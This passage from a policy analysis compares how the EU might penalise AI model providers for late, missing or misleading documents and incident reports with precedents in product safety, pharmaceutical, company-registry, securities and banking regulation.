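Two pending cases could add to these precedents. In July 2026 the Commission accused Temu of failing to provide documents during an inspection under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026). If that leads to a fine, the amount will help show how severely the Commission punishes such failures. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services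 Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened that case in April 2024, so the preliminary findings alone took more than two and a half years.

None of the fines in the table punished a company only for sending a document late, although some financial regulators charge automatically for lateness. The Commission has mostly imposed large procedural fines for false or poor-quality information. A provider that submits a good document a few weeks late would probably face a fine on this scale only if it had done real harm or had been late repeatedly.

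### When lateness pays

A company that thinks only about money will compare what it gains from delay with the fine it expects. Delay pays if:

gain from delay > chance of a fine × size of the fine

A company breaks even when the chance of being fined equals its gain divided by the fine. The gains in these examples are invented. The company with a turnover of EUR 400 million saves EUR 300,000 by publishing its training summary a year late. The one with EUR 50 billion earns an extra EUR 200 million by releasing a model four weeks early, before finishing the risk assessment.

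| Turnover | Gain from delay | Fine | Break-even chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 400 million | EUR 300,000 | EUR 15 million (the maximum) | 2% |
| EUR 400 million | EUR 300,000 | EUR 500,000 | 60% |
| EUR 50 billion | EUR 200 million | EUR 1.5 billion (the maximum) | 13% |
| EUR 50 billion | EUR 200 million | EUR 200 million (as for Temu) | 100% |
| EUR 50 billion | EUR 200 million | EUR 120 million (as for X) | Over 100% |

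With a fine like the one on X, the larger company would profit from releasing early even if it were certain to be fined. With a fine like Temu's, it would break even only if a fine were certain. The maximum fine would deter the company if the chance of being fined were about one in seven, but the Commission's fines in the Facebook and GE cases were far below the legal maximum.

The chance of a fine is also lower than the chance of detection, because the Commission does not fine every breach it finds. If it detects 60% of such breaches and fines a quarter of those, the chance of a fine is 15%. The fine would then have to be about EUR 1.3 billion to cancel a gain of EUR 200 million.

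Delay further weakens the deterrent effect of a fine. The inquiry into X took two years (Goodwin, *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*, 2025). If the larger company expects to earn 10% a year on its money, a fine of EUR 1.5 billion two years from now costs it about EUR 1.24 billion in today's terms, and the break-even chance of being fined rises from 13% to 16%.

A daily penalty would help most with a company that is already late. At EUR 6.85 million a day, the larger company would lose its EUR 200 million gain in about 30 days. But the payments would start only on a date set by the Commission, so they would shorten a delay that officials had discovered without punishing the company for the days before that date.

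This calculation leaves out several consequences of being late. A company that misses deadlines may lose the AI Office's trust and face more questions, and business customers may hesitate to build on a model whose provider is under investigation. Deliberate delay is also an aggravating factor, so a company whose internal emails contain a calculation like this one should expect a higher fine than one that was late through carelessness.

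Providers gain little by delaying most documents. Writing a technical file costs little compared with training a model, so even a modest fine deters delay if the Commission regularly checks whether the file exists. The incentive to be late is strongest when the document depends on work that holds up a release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. In those cases, the Commission should consider the provider's gain when setting the fine, since a fine smaller than the gain would hardly be "dissuasive". For documents that cost little to produce, the Commission would achieve more by checking many providers than by imposing a few very large fines.

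### Penalties in California and New York

Two American states have also created penalties for missing safety documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws are aimed at developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and in both states the attorney general has to seek the penalty in court.

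These amounts are very small for such companies. For the developer with a turnover of EUR 50 billion, the EU maximum is more than a thousand times the Californian maximum. Even a certain penalty of $1 million would not affect its decision to release a model four weeks early, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

California's law is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. Breaking a framework written under the EU's code of practice is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act.

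## How product safety law treats missing paperwork and late reports

The Commission has not yet punished a model provider, but regulators of consumer goods, vehicles and medicines have long dealt with missing documents and late reports, and they treat the two differently. They usually give a manufacturer that lacks a document a set time to produce it, called a cure period, before taking stronger action. A company that knew of a hazard and did not report it can't undo the delay by reporting later, because people may have been hurt in the meantime.

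### Missing paperwork

EU law requires manufacturers of many products, from toys to radios, to write technical documentation, sign a declaration that the product conforms to the rules and put the CE mark on it. If one of these is missing or faulty, the product is "formally non-compliant", whether or not it is dangerous. The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven defects:

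- The CE mark breaks the rules on how to affix it.
- The CE mark is missing.
- The provider has not drawn up an EU declaration of conformity.
- The declaration contains errors.
- The provider has not registered the system in the EU database.
- The provider has no authorised representative, where it needs one.
- Technical documentation is not available.

A national authority that finds any of these defects must order the provider to correct it, and may set a deadline. If the defect persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or make sure it leaves the market "without delay". The measure must be proportionate, but the authority does not have to show that the system could hurt anyone.

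artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 83* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article applies. In practice, authorities will have little to enforce with it before December 2027, when the first of the postponed requirements for high-risk systems take effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, has a similar list of six defects, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 58 Formal non-compliance* (2024). Compared with Article 83 of the AI Act, it leaves out registration and the authorised representative but adds a missing identification number for the outside body that assessed the product. It also covers documentation that is "not complete", whereas Article 83 mentions only documentation that is not available. A provider of a high-risk AI system with an incomplete technical file could therefore argue that Article 83 does not apply, though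 it may still be breaking other parts of the AI Act.

Neither list includes lateness. A manufacturer that completes its file a week after the inspection ends the formal non-compliance, however long the file was missing. The lists cover false content only where it makes the declaration incorrect. The procedure therefore suits missing documents and some incomplete ones, but authorities need other powers, including fines, to deal with other breaches, such as lateness.

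### How the powers over models differ

The table sets these two articles beside Article 93, the Commission's power to order measures from model providers.

| | High-risk AI systems (Article 83) | Products with digital elements (Article 58) | General-purpose models (Article 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | National authority | National authority | Commission |
| List of defects | Seven | Six | None; refers to Articles 53 and 54 as a whole |
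| Missing technical file | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Incomplete technical file | Not listed | Covered | Covered |
| Missing EU representative | Covered | Not listed | Covered |
| Failure to register or notify | Registration covered | Not listed | Notification not covered |
| Must the authority order a correction? | Yes | Yes | No, it "may" |
| Cure period | Authority may set one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
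| If the defect persists | Authority must restrict or remove the product | Same | No fixed next step |

The biggest difference is how much discretion the authority has. The company in the earlier example missed a 60-day deadline for its technical file. If it had been selling a high-risk system under Article 83, the authority would have had to restrict or remove that system. Because it sells a model, the Commission can fine it, restrict the model, send another letter or do nothing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the same difference after serious incidents, where the Act expressly requires authorities to take measures over high-risk systems but lets the Commission decide whether to intervene on models.

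Some of this discretion is justified because removing a model can disrupt thousands of products built on it, which is rarely true of a badly labelled phone charger. But it also means that a provider cannot predict what will happen if it ignores a missing document, and competitors cannot tell whether the Commission treats everyone alike.

The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty without new legislation. It could announce that it will normally allow, for example, 30 days for a missing training summary and 60 for a missing technical file, then open proceedings for a fine if the provider still hasn't supplied the document. This would keep the useful part of Article 83, a known sequence with a deadline, without making removal from the market the automatic next step.

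### How often authorities find formal defects

The charts in the European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard show the number of investigations and cases of non-compliance across the EU, but do not separate missing paperwork from dangerous products.

Germany publishes better figures for electronic equipment. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that it checked nearly 2,100 types of equipment in shops in 2025 and found that 58% broke the rules. Its *Statistik Marktüberwachung 2025* (2026) lists formal defects in 1,160 of 2,131 types, or 54%. Of these, 101 also had technical faults, and another 75 types had only technical faults. But the regulator measured only 467 types in a laboratory, which costs much more than checking papers, so it would have missed technical faults in many of the others.

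Most of these cases end without a ban:

| Year | Orders to correct defects | Sales bans | Bans as a share of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 872 | 28 | 3% |
| 2025 | 684 | 23 | 3% |

The regulator issues a ban if the company does not comply with the order, according to the 2025 figures and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Statistik Marktüberwachung 2024* (2025). The low share of bans suggests that the orders usually work, but it does not prove that 97% of companies corrected their products, because the figures mix formal and technical defects and a company can also comply by withdrawing its product. In 2025, for example, the manufacturer of an inverter that caused too much interference stopped making and selling it after the regulator asked for a correction.

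The regulator is stricter at the border. In 2025 it turned away 89% of the 8,202 suspicious consignments that customs officers reported to it. One was a games console with no CE mark, declaration of conformity, German manual or manufacturer's address. Stopping such a product before anyone has bought it does the public little harm. The AI Office has no equivalent opportunity, because a foreign provider can enter the EU market by opening its service to European customers without anyone checking its paperwork first.

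In a 2024 campaign, German officials asked the EU-based contacts for 11 products on a foreign online platform to send their conformity papers. In nine cases, the officials reported formal defects to the platform, which removed the offer. They had chosen a suspicious part of the market, so the rate is weak evidence about products in general. But the campaign shows that having a named contact in the EU doesn't guarantee that proper documents exist. The AI Office could run the same check on model providers' representatives, who must keep a copy of the technical file.

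### Do bad papers mean a bad product?

Two joint European campaigns tested whether products with poor paperwork also performed worse. National authorities bought USB hubs and LED lights, checked their documents and measured whether they emitted more electromagnetic interference than the standards allow. EMC ADCO, the group in which these authorities cooperate, reported the results in its *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) and *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020).

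| Declaration of conformity | USB hubs that passed | LED lights that passed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 44 (84%) | 48 of 62 (77%) | 80% |
| Incorrect | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 52% |
| Not available | 5 of 13 (38%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 54% |

For USB hubs, a bad declaration was a strong warning sign. LED lights with incorrect declarations passed slightly more often than those with correct ones, but only 13 lights had incorrect declarations. Products with no declaration did worse in both campaigns. This is reasonable evidence for using a missing document to decide what to test next, but not for assuming that the product is unsafe.

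Complete paperwork does not guarantee that a product meets the technical requirements. In 2024 the German regulator found a charger that met every formal requirement but exceeded the interference limits so badly that the regulator rated the risk as high.

The campaigns also found that companies took more care over what customers can see. Among the USB hubs, 90% had a correct CE mark and 57% had a correct declaration, but only 28% of the technical files passed. The authorities requested just 29 of these files and may have picked doubtful products. The drop was smaller for LED lights, from 91% to 64% and then 61%. Still, if model providers behave similarly, their confidential technical files could be in a worse state than their public training summaries.

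The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) advises authorities not to treat missing information as mere formal non-compliance if the gap could create a risk, as when a product lacks safety instructions. The AI Office could sensibly adopt this rule. It can wait 60 days for a missing licence description in a technical file, but it should act faster if a provider has not told customers that its model fails at a task they use it for.

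### Peloton and the cost of waiting

American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they learn that a product may have a seriously hazardous defect. Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath it. It notified the CPSC in March 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement With Peloton* (2023). By then it had received more than 150 incident reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child.

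Peloton and the CPSC announced a recall in May 2021. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000 (CPSC, *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty*, 2023). It also had to maintain a stronger compliance programme and report on it every year for five years.

The penalty was only partly for lateness, because the CPSC also accused Peloton of distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. According to *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures*, Commissioner Richard Trumka explained that two distinct violations allowed a penalty above the maximum for one. *Commissioner Mary T. Boyle Statement on Peloton's Agreement* (Boyle, 2023) describes the amount as closely tracking the legal maximum. The CPSC was therefore willing to impose close to the maximum penalty in a case involving a death, whereas the European Commission's procedural fines on Facebook and General Electric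 were far below the limit.

Arnold & Porter adds that the regulator alleged Peloton had considered a design change to prevent such accidents years before it reported them. Even making a change does not replace the report, as a more recent case shows. Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports of treadmills that suddenly sped up, slowed down or stopped, 71 of them involving injuries. It changed production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard but did not immediately tell the regulator, and incidents continued. It agreed to pay $16.875 million, according to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

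An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If someone uses its model to help with a cyberattack, engineers may add a filter the next day and assume they need do nothing more. The fix protects the company's own users, but other developers with similar models learn nothing, and the AI Office cannot check whether the filter works.

### Cruise and the report that left out the worst part

Cruise, a driverless-car developer majority-owned by General Motors, reported an accident on time. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

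The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report such a crash within one day of learning of it and to file an update on the tenth day. The form asked for details of what happened after the crash, but neither of the two reports Cruise filed mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first formally reported the dragging on 3 November, a month after the crash.

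The regulator found the omission by watching a video it had requested from Cruise. Cruise had supplied the video on 3 October, before it filed its first report, so the regulator already had evidence that contradicted the company's account.

The consent order of 26 September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise. The company also had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports, meet with NHTSA every quarter, and report every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. The order has a term of two years, with an option to add a third. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them.

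Prosecutors pursued the same omission as a crime. Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a further $500,000, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.

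Cruise filed its first report promptly, and most of it may well have been accurate. A regulator that checked only whether reports were on time would have marked Cruise as compliant. The AI Office can guard against this by requesting the underlying records along with a company's account of a serious incident. For an AI agent, those records would be logs of its actions, including any it took after someone tried to stop it.

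### Roche and a case without a fine

The European Commission handled the third case itself. Drug companies must assess reports of possible side effects and pass on those that qualify. In 2012 British inspectors found about 80,000 reports that the drug company Roche had not evaluated, including about 15,161 deaths, according to PharmTech's *Roche Under EMA Investigation*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) cautioned that the number of reports could turn out lower and that the medicines had not necessarily caused the deaths.

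At the Commission's request, the agency opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines. The case then moved slowly between the two institutions:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2012 | EMA opens the procedure |
| 14 April 2014 | EMA completes its first report |
| July 2015 | The Commission sends the file back for further inquiry |
| 1 July 2016 | EMA sends its final report |
| 15 December 2017 | The Commission closes the case without a penalty |

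The European Commission's case against Roche was the first under the EU's regulation on penalties for drug companies, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). Roche faced a maximum fine of US$685m, but the Commission never sent it formal objections, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017) confirms that the case closed without penalty. The dates of the investigation come from EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*.

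The Commission explained that it was satisfied with Roche's corrective work. Roche had accepted all the inspectors' findings and repaired its reporting system. EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reported in 2016 that the additional data revealed no important new safety concerns and did not change the medicines' authorisations. Nobody could have known this until the reports were read.

In the merger case against Facebook, by contrast, the Commission imposed a fine even though the false information had not changed its decision. Facebook had answered a specific question incorrectly, while Roche had failed to process a large number of reports and then cooperated. If the Commission follows the Roche case, a model provider with a chaotic system for incident reports could avoid a fine by rebuilding it, but a provider that lies about an incident could not rely on the same treatment.

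### Speed, penalties and correction

| Company | Time to a penalty or closure | Penalty | What the company had to do, or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton | 22 months after its report | $19.065 million | Stronger compliance programme, five annual reports |
| Johnson | 45 months after the recall | $16.875 million | Product safety supervisor, annual reports for three years |
| Cruise | 12 months after the crash | $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 criminal fine | Corrective plan, quarterly meetings, regular reports |
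| Roche | 62 months after the procedure opened | None | Repaired its system during the investigation |

Cruise's case was probably the quickest because it involved one event, two short reports and a video, whereas officials in Roche's case had to assess thousands of records. This is a reason for the AI Office to open a narrow case about one missing or misleading report where the facts are clear, even if it suspects wider problems.

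Penalties did not rise with the number of people at risk. Cruise's two payments together came to about a tenth of what Peloton paid, and Roche, with by far the most unprocessed reports, paid nothing. The laws and the conduct differ too much to derive a penalty scale from four cases. The laws also set different tests of fault. The CPSC accused both treadmill companies of *knowingly* failing to report, but under the AI Act negligence is enough.

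All four cases led the company to change how it handled reports, which arguably matters more than the money. The American regulators wrote these changes into settlements that they can enforce. The European Commission would find that harder with a model provider. Its power to order compliance does not cover incident reports, and it can make a provider's commitments binding only if they reduce a systemic risk. It might argue that a better reporting system does so. Otherwise it would have to do what it did with Roche, and let the company fix its reporting system while a fine remained possible.

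### Where the comparison with products breaks down

The officials who tested the USB hubs had a technical standard that set exact limits on how much interference each hub was allowed to emit. No comparable limit exists for most of the risks of an AI model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even the planned standard on the accuracy of high-risk systems offers ways to measure accuracy but no threshold for "accurate enough". Delays to the standards were also a key reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

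Product surveillance involves checking that a document exists and that the product matches it. The AI Office can copy the first check more readily than the second, which makes a missing file more serious for a model than for an ordinary product. An inspector who finds no papers for a USB hub can buy the hub and measure it within days. Without a technical file, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model with few agreed tests and without knowing what the provider had already found.

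Product law also assumes that a design stays the same. The Product Compliance Network advises that one sample is enough to check for a design fault, because every unit would have the same fault. But a provider may change an AI model several times a year, and users can give the model new tools that alter what it can do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes stable risks and clear boundaries, and that these assumptions become "brittle" when models act as autonomous agents.

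A company could spend a 60-day cure period writing a thorough file on a model version that it replaces just before the deadline. An order to produce documents should therefore name the versions it covers and require the company to update the file when it changes the model.

However, the difference is one of degree, since documents about models go out of date much faster. The Cyber Resilience Act applies the formal non-compliance procedure to software, which also changes after sale. Authorities already know that documents can go out of date, because the product guidance warns that a conformity assessment from ten years ago may no longer be valid.

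Incident reports raise a different difficulty, because it may be unclear what caused the harm. When a treadmill pulls a child underneath it, the product involved is obvious. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm from an AI agent may result from the model, a tool it used, the customer's settings or another company's agent. Each company may hold only part of the evidence, so a provider could spend weeks working out in good faith whether its model caused the harm.

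Medicines are a better comparison. A patient who dies while taking a drug may have died of the illness, but the company still has to assess the report, and regulators look for patterns across many such cases. The code of practice similarly requires signatories to report when they have a reasonable suspicion. Other providers have no such explicit rule, so they have more room to wait for proof before reporting.

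The Cruise order may be the most useful precedent for models, because driverless cars also have software that changes and few settled safety tests. Without waiting for a standard, the regulator required Cruise to summarize each important software update and report against Cruise's own safety benchmarks. The regulator and Cruise were to agree on the specific measurements, which the regulator expected to change as Cruise's operations developed.

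Supervision through quarterly meetings and four sets of regular reports is manageable for one company, but the AI Office's safety unit would struggle to supervise every developer of advanced models this way. It would make more sense to reserve such close supervision for providers that have already filed a late or misleading report.

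## How financial regulators treat late and missing filings

A company registry knows in advance when every company's accounts are due, so it can penalise lateness without an investigation, whereas a product inspector usually learns that a document is missing only by asking for it. Companies that file late with a stock market regulator may also find it harder to raise money, even if they aren't fined.

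### Automatic penalties at the UK company registry

Every limited company in the UK must send accounts each year to Companies House, the government's company registry. A private company normally has nine months from the end of its financial year, and a public company has six. Companies House's *Late filing penalties* sets out a scale that depends only on the type of company and the length of the delay:

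| Delay | Private company | Public company |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | £150 | £750 |
| Over 1 month, up to 3 months | £375 | £1,500 |
| Over 3 months, up to 6 months | £750 | £3,000 |
| Over 6 months | £1,500 | £7,500 |

The penalty doubles if the company was also late the year before.

A private company whose financial year ended on 31 December 2025 had to file its accounts by 30 September 2026. If they reach the registry on 10 December, the company owes £375, or £750 if its previous accounts were also late. A public company with the same year-end had to file by 30 June, so it owes £3,000 for accounts that arrive on 10 December, or £6,000 if its previous accounts were late.

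The registry accepts few excuses. An appeal is unlikely to succeed if the company's only reason is that its accountant was ill or that it did not know the rules. A company can ask for more time, but only before the deadline and only for exceptional reasons. If the balance sheet is unsigned, the registry returns the accounts, and the company pays a penalty if the corrected version arrives late. The registry therefore treats an obviously incomplete document as missing, so officials do not have to decide how serious the defect is.

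The penalty rises in steps, so a private company that is one day late owes £150 and can wait almost another month without owing more. After six months the penalty stops rising. The registry can then strike the company off the register, and its directors can face prosecution because failing to file is a criminal offence. According to Macfarlanes' *Companies House is ramping up prosecutions for late accounts*, prosecution is for serious or repeated cases, and a court can disqualify a director for up to five years. MLex's *Hundreds of directors prosecuted over filing issues, says UK's Companies House* (2026) reports that 23 directors were disqualified after convictions in the first half of 2026. Their fines totalled £17,800, an average of less than £800 each, so the ban on running a company was surely the heavier punishment. The AI Act has no comparable sanction against the directors of a model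 provider.

The latest totals are in Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026):

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties imposed | 297,682 | 303,412 |
| Of which doubled for repeated lateness | 75,062 | 73,374 |
| Total value | £157 million | £156 million |
| Cash collected | £86.5 million | £93.2 million |
| Debt written off | £80.2 million | £106.9 million |
| Appeals received | 53,737 | 56,888 |

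The registry imposes penalties automatically, but collecting them is much harder. It used its discretion to waive only 3.4% of their value. In 2025–26, however, it wrote off more than it collected, mostly because its debt collectors had tried everything or the company no longer existed. The amounts written off and collected include penalties from earlier years, so they do not show what share of one year's penalties goes unpaid.

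### Do automatic penalties make companies punctual?

The British totals don't show how well penalties deter late filing, because they count the companies that were late but not those that filed on time to avoid a penalty. About 24% of the penalties went to companies that had been late at least two years running, so a first penalty evidently does not deter every company. The amounts have not changed since February 2009, and inflation has reduced their real value.

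Germany offers better evidence. Until 2007, German authorities pursued companies for not publishing their accounts only when someone asked them to, and fewer than one in ten limited companies published. Since then, the Federal Office of Justice has systematically pursued companies that miss the deadline. It gives them six weeks to publish, then fines those that still haven't, normally at least €2,500. The share of companies that publish rose to roughly 90%. Germany introduced electronic filing at the same time and there was no control group, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the fines. The old law also provided for fines, so the most important change was probably that the authorities began to check every company.

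A small fixed penalty can also increase lateness. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a large AI developer could easily treat a published late fee the same way.

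### Delay with notice in the United States

American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. A company that cannot meet a deadline must file a notice, Form 12b-25 (also called Form NT), no later than one business day after the report was due. The notice gives the company up to 15 extra days for an annual report and five for a quarterly one, according to Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Highlights Late Filing Disclosure Risks*. A report filed within the extension counts as on time.

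In return, the company must explain in reasonable detail why the filing is late and state that it could not have avoided the delay without "unreasonable effort or expense". According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Eight Companies and Signals Need for Better Disclosures*, the company must also disclose whether it expects its results to change significantly from the earlier period.

If an annual report is due on Monday 1 March 2027, the company must file its notice by 2 March and the report by 16 March. Investors therefore learn almost at once that the report will be late. The SEC does not have to approve the extension, so the system takes little staff time.

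The weak point of a late-filing notice is that the company writes its own explanation. In April 2021, the SEC (2021) charged eight companies whose notices left out the real reason for the delay, which was that they expected to correct earlier accounts. They announced the corrections between 4 and 14 days after filing the notices. All eight agreed to pay penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The five companies with one deficient notice and no other violation paid $25,000 each. The other three paid $50,000 each, one because it had filed two deficient notices and two because they had also filed a report late.

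The SEC brought five similar cases on 22 August 2023, according to Goodwin's *Recent SEC's Enforcement Actions Highlight Continued Focus on Late Filing Disclosures* (2023). Mondaq's *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder That Rule 12b-25 Requires* puts the penalties at between $35,000 and $60,000.

These are small sums, but the AI Office could use the same method to detect violations. SEC staff used data analysis to look for companies that announced a correction soon after giving notice of a delay. They could compare the companies' own earlier and later statements, so they did not need an informer or an inspection. If an AI provider blames a late model report on staff illness and discloses a failed safety test ten days later, officials have a good reason to ask when it knew about the test.

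### Consequences that need no fine

For many American companies, the penalty for a misleading notice matters less than the privileges they lose by filing late. The most important privilege is the use of Form S-3, which lets a company register securities in advance and sell them quickly when the market is favourable. To use the form, a company must have filed its reports on time for at least 12 months, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Significant Registered Offering Reform* (2026). One report filed a day late can therefore shut a company out for a year. A company hoping to raise several hundred million dollars would gladly pay $25,000 to keep its access to the form.

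The law firm Olshan points out that a valid late-filing notice protects a company's Form S-3 eligibility and keeps the stock exchange from starting delisting procedures. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give notice even when they doubt they can finish the report in the extra time.

If the report still does not appear, the consequences become harsher:

| Who acts | Measure | Usual limit |
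|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Asks for a plan to regain compliance | 60 days to submit it, about six months in total to file |
| New York Stock Exchange | Allows a period for the company to file | Six months, which the exchange can extend to about twelve |
| Either exchange | Delists the shares | After a chance to appeal |
| SEC | Suspends trading | Ten business days |
| SEC | Revokes the registration of the shares | After a hearing |

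Investors can often still trade shares elsewhere after an exchange delists them. After the SEC revokes a registration, brokers are no longer allowed to trade the shares, so shareholders who did nothing wrong can be left with an investment they cannot sell. The exchanges reduce the harm by announcing the problem months before delisting, which gives investors time to decide whether to sell.

Investors often react long before then. Accounting researchers generally find that share prices fall around the time of late-filing notices. It is hard to establish how much of the fall is a reaction to lateness itself, because the same notice may reveal weaker results or problems in the accounts. Managers know that investors may suspect the worst when a report is missing, which gives them a reason to file on time apart from SEC enforcement.

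### Changes to the American rules in 2026

The SEC proposed two relevant changes in May 2026 but does not appear to have adopted either by early December.

Dunshee's *Registered Offering Reform* (2026) explains that the first would let a company keep using Form S-3 after one late filing in the relevant period, provided it filed within seven calendar days of the original deadline. The SEC considers the present rule potentially "disproportionately harsh" for a single late filing.

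The seven days would run from the original due date, even if the company had given notice of a delay. For the annual report due on 1 March 2027, this would produce some odd results:

| What the company does | Can it still use Form S-3? |
|---|---|
| Gives notice and files on 16 March | Yes, the report counts as punctual |
| Gives notice and files on 17 March | No, the report is 16 days late |
| Gives no notice and files on 8 March | Yes, if this is its only late filing |
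| Gives no notice and files on 9 March | No |

The second company loses the privilege even though it told investors about the delay, while the third keeps it without having told them anything. This result is defensible because the third company filed much faster, but it slightly weakens the incentive to give notice.

The proposal would also abolish several other conditions for Form S-3, including the requirement that publicly held shares be worth at least $75 million. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026) describes current and timely reporting as the main remaining condition. One short delay would then have milder consequences for a company than it does now, but a record of timely filing would matter more. Only exchange-listed companies with at least 12 months of timely reports could use automatic registration, the most convenient version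 of the procedure.

The other proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still called it a proposal on 24 November and argued that the proposal overstates the benefits. Of more than 170,000 comment letters, 99.5% opposed the change, according to a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who dislike a proposal are more likely to write, so the count does not measure general opinion. Companies that switched would have fewer deadlines to miss, but there would also be longer periods in which a missing report could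 not warn investors.

### Discretionary fines in the EU

The EU's Transparency Directive requires companies listed on regulated markets to publish their annual reports within four months of the end of the financial year and half-yearly reports within three months of the end of the period. National authorities decide whether to fine a late company and how much. Each member state must allow fines of at least up to the highest of these amounts:

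- €10 million
- 5% of annual turnover
- twice the profit gained or loss avoided through the breach

Article 101 of the AI Act does not link the maximum fine to the company's gain. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of €50 million gains €20 million by releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment. The AI Act caps the fine at €15 million, so the start-up would still be €5 million ahead if it paid the maximum. Under the directive's formula, the cap would be €40 million, twice the gain.

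This gap could matter especially for AI companies, since a young developer may have little revenue but gain a great deal from releasing a new model first. Regulators would find that gain hard to calculate, and most fines would be far below the ceiling. But legislators could copy the third limit into Article 101 without changing how the Commission handles ordinary cases.

The directive also specifies that if a company belongs to a group that publishes consolidated accounts, the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 does not specify whether group turnover counts.

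### Abanca and the two-hour deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has fined the Spanish bank Abanca for reporting a cyberattack two days late. Malicious software infected Abanca's systems in February 2019. The bank responded by suspending online banking, cash machines and international payments, among other services, according to MFSA's *ECB Sanctions ABANCA for Failing to Report Cyber Incident within Deadline* (2022).

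Banks supervised by the ECB must report a significant cyber incident within two hours of detecting it. Abanca knew by 26 February that it had suffered such an incident and had to report it, but it did so 46 hours after the deadline (ECB, *La BCE sanctionne ABANCA pour défaut de déclaration d'un cyberincident*, 2022). The ECB found that the bank had knowingly broken the rule and fined it €3,145,000 (ECB, 2022).

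The ECB's main concern was that the two-day delay hindered it from assessing Abanca's condition and from responding in time to possible threats to other banks. Abanca may have protected its own customers by shutting down its services, but doing so could not warn anyone else. The American treadmill maker Johnson made a similar mistake when it changed its production without telling the regulator.

Abanca took about two days to report its cyberattack. The AI code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fast reporting is easier for banks because they usually know at once that an attack hit their own systems, whereas a model provider may first have to find out whether its model was involved. Even so, the comparison makes it difficult for a signatory to argue that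 five days is too short for an initial report.

The ECB decided the ABANCA case on 7 December 2022, more than three and a half years after the attack (ECB, *Imposition of an administrative penalty on ABANCA Corporación Bancaria, S.A*, 2022). The penalty took this long even though the deadline was precise and the facts seem simple, so the AI Office should not assume that it can resolve a clear breach quickly.

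Abanca was late again in 2024, this time with an assessment of how much climate and environmental risks mattered to its business. Koranyi (2025) reports that the ECB imposed a periodic penalty of €187,650 for 65 days of non-compliance. Finadium's *ECB fines Abanca €187.7k for climate risk compliance breach* notes that such penalties build up for each day of infringement. The average was:

187,650 ÷ 65 ≈ €2,887 a day

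This closely resembles the case of a model provider that has not finished its risk assessment, except that the Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties on model providers. The ECB had also published its expectations beforehand and then turned them into binding decisions with deadlines.

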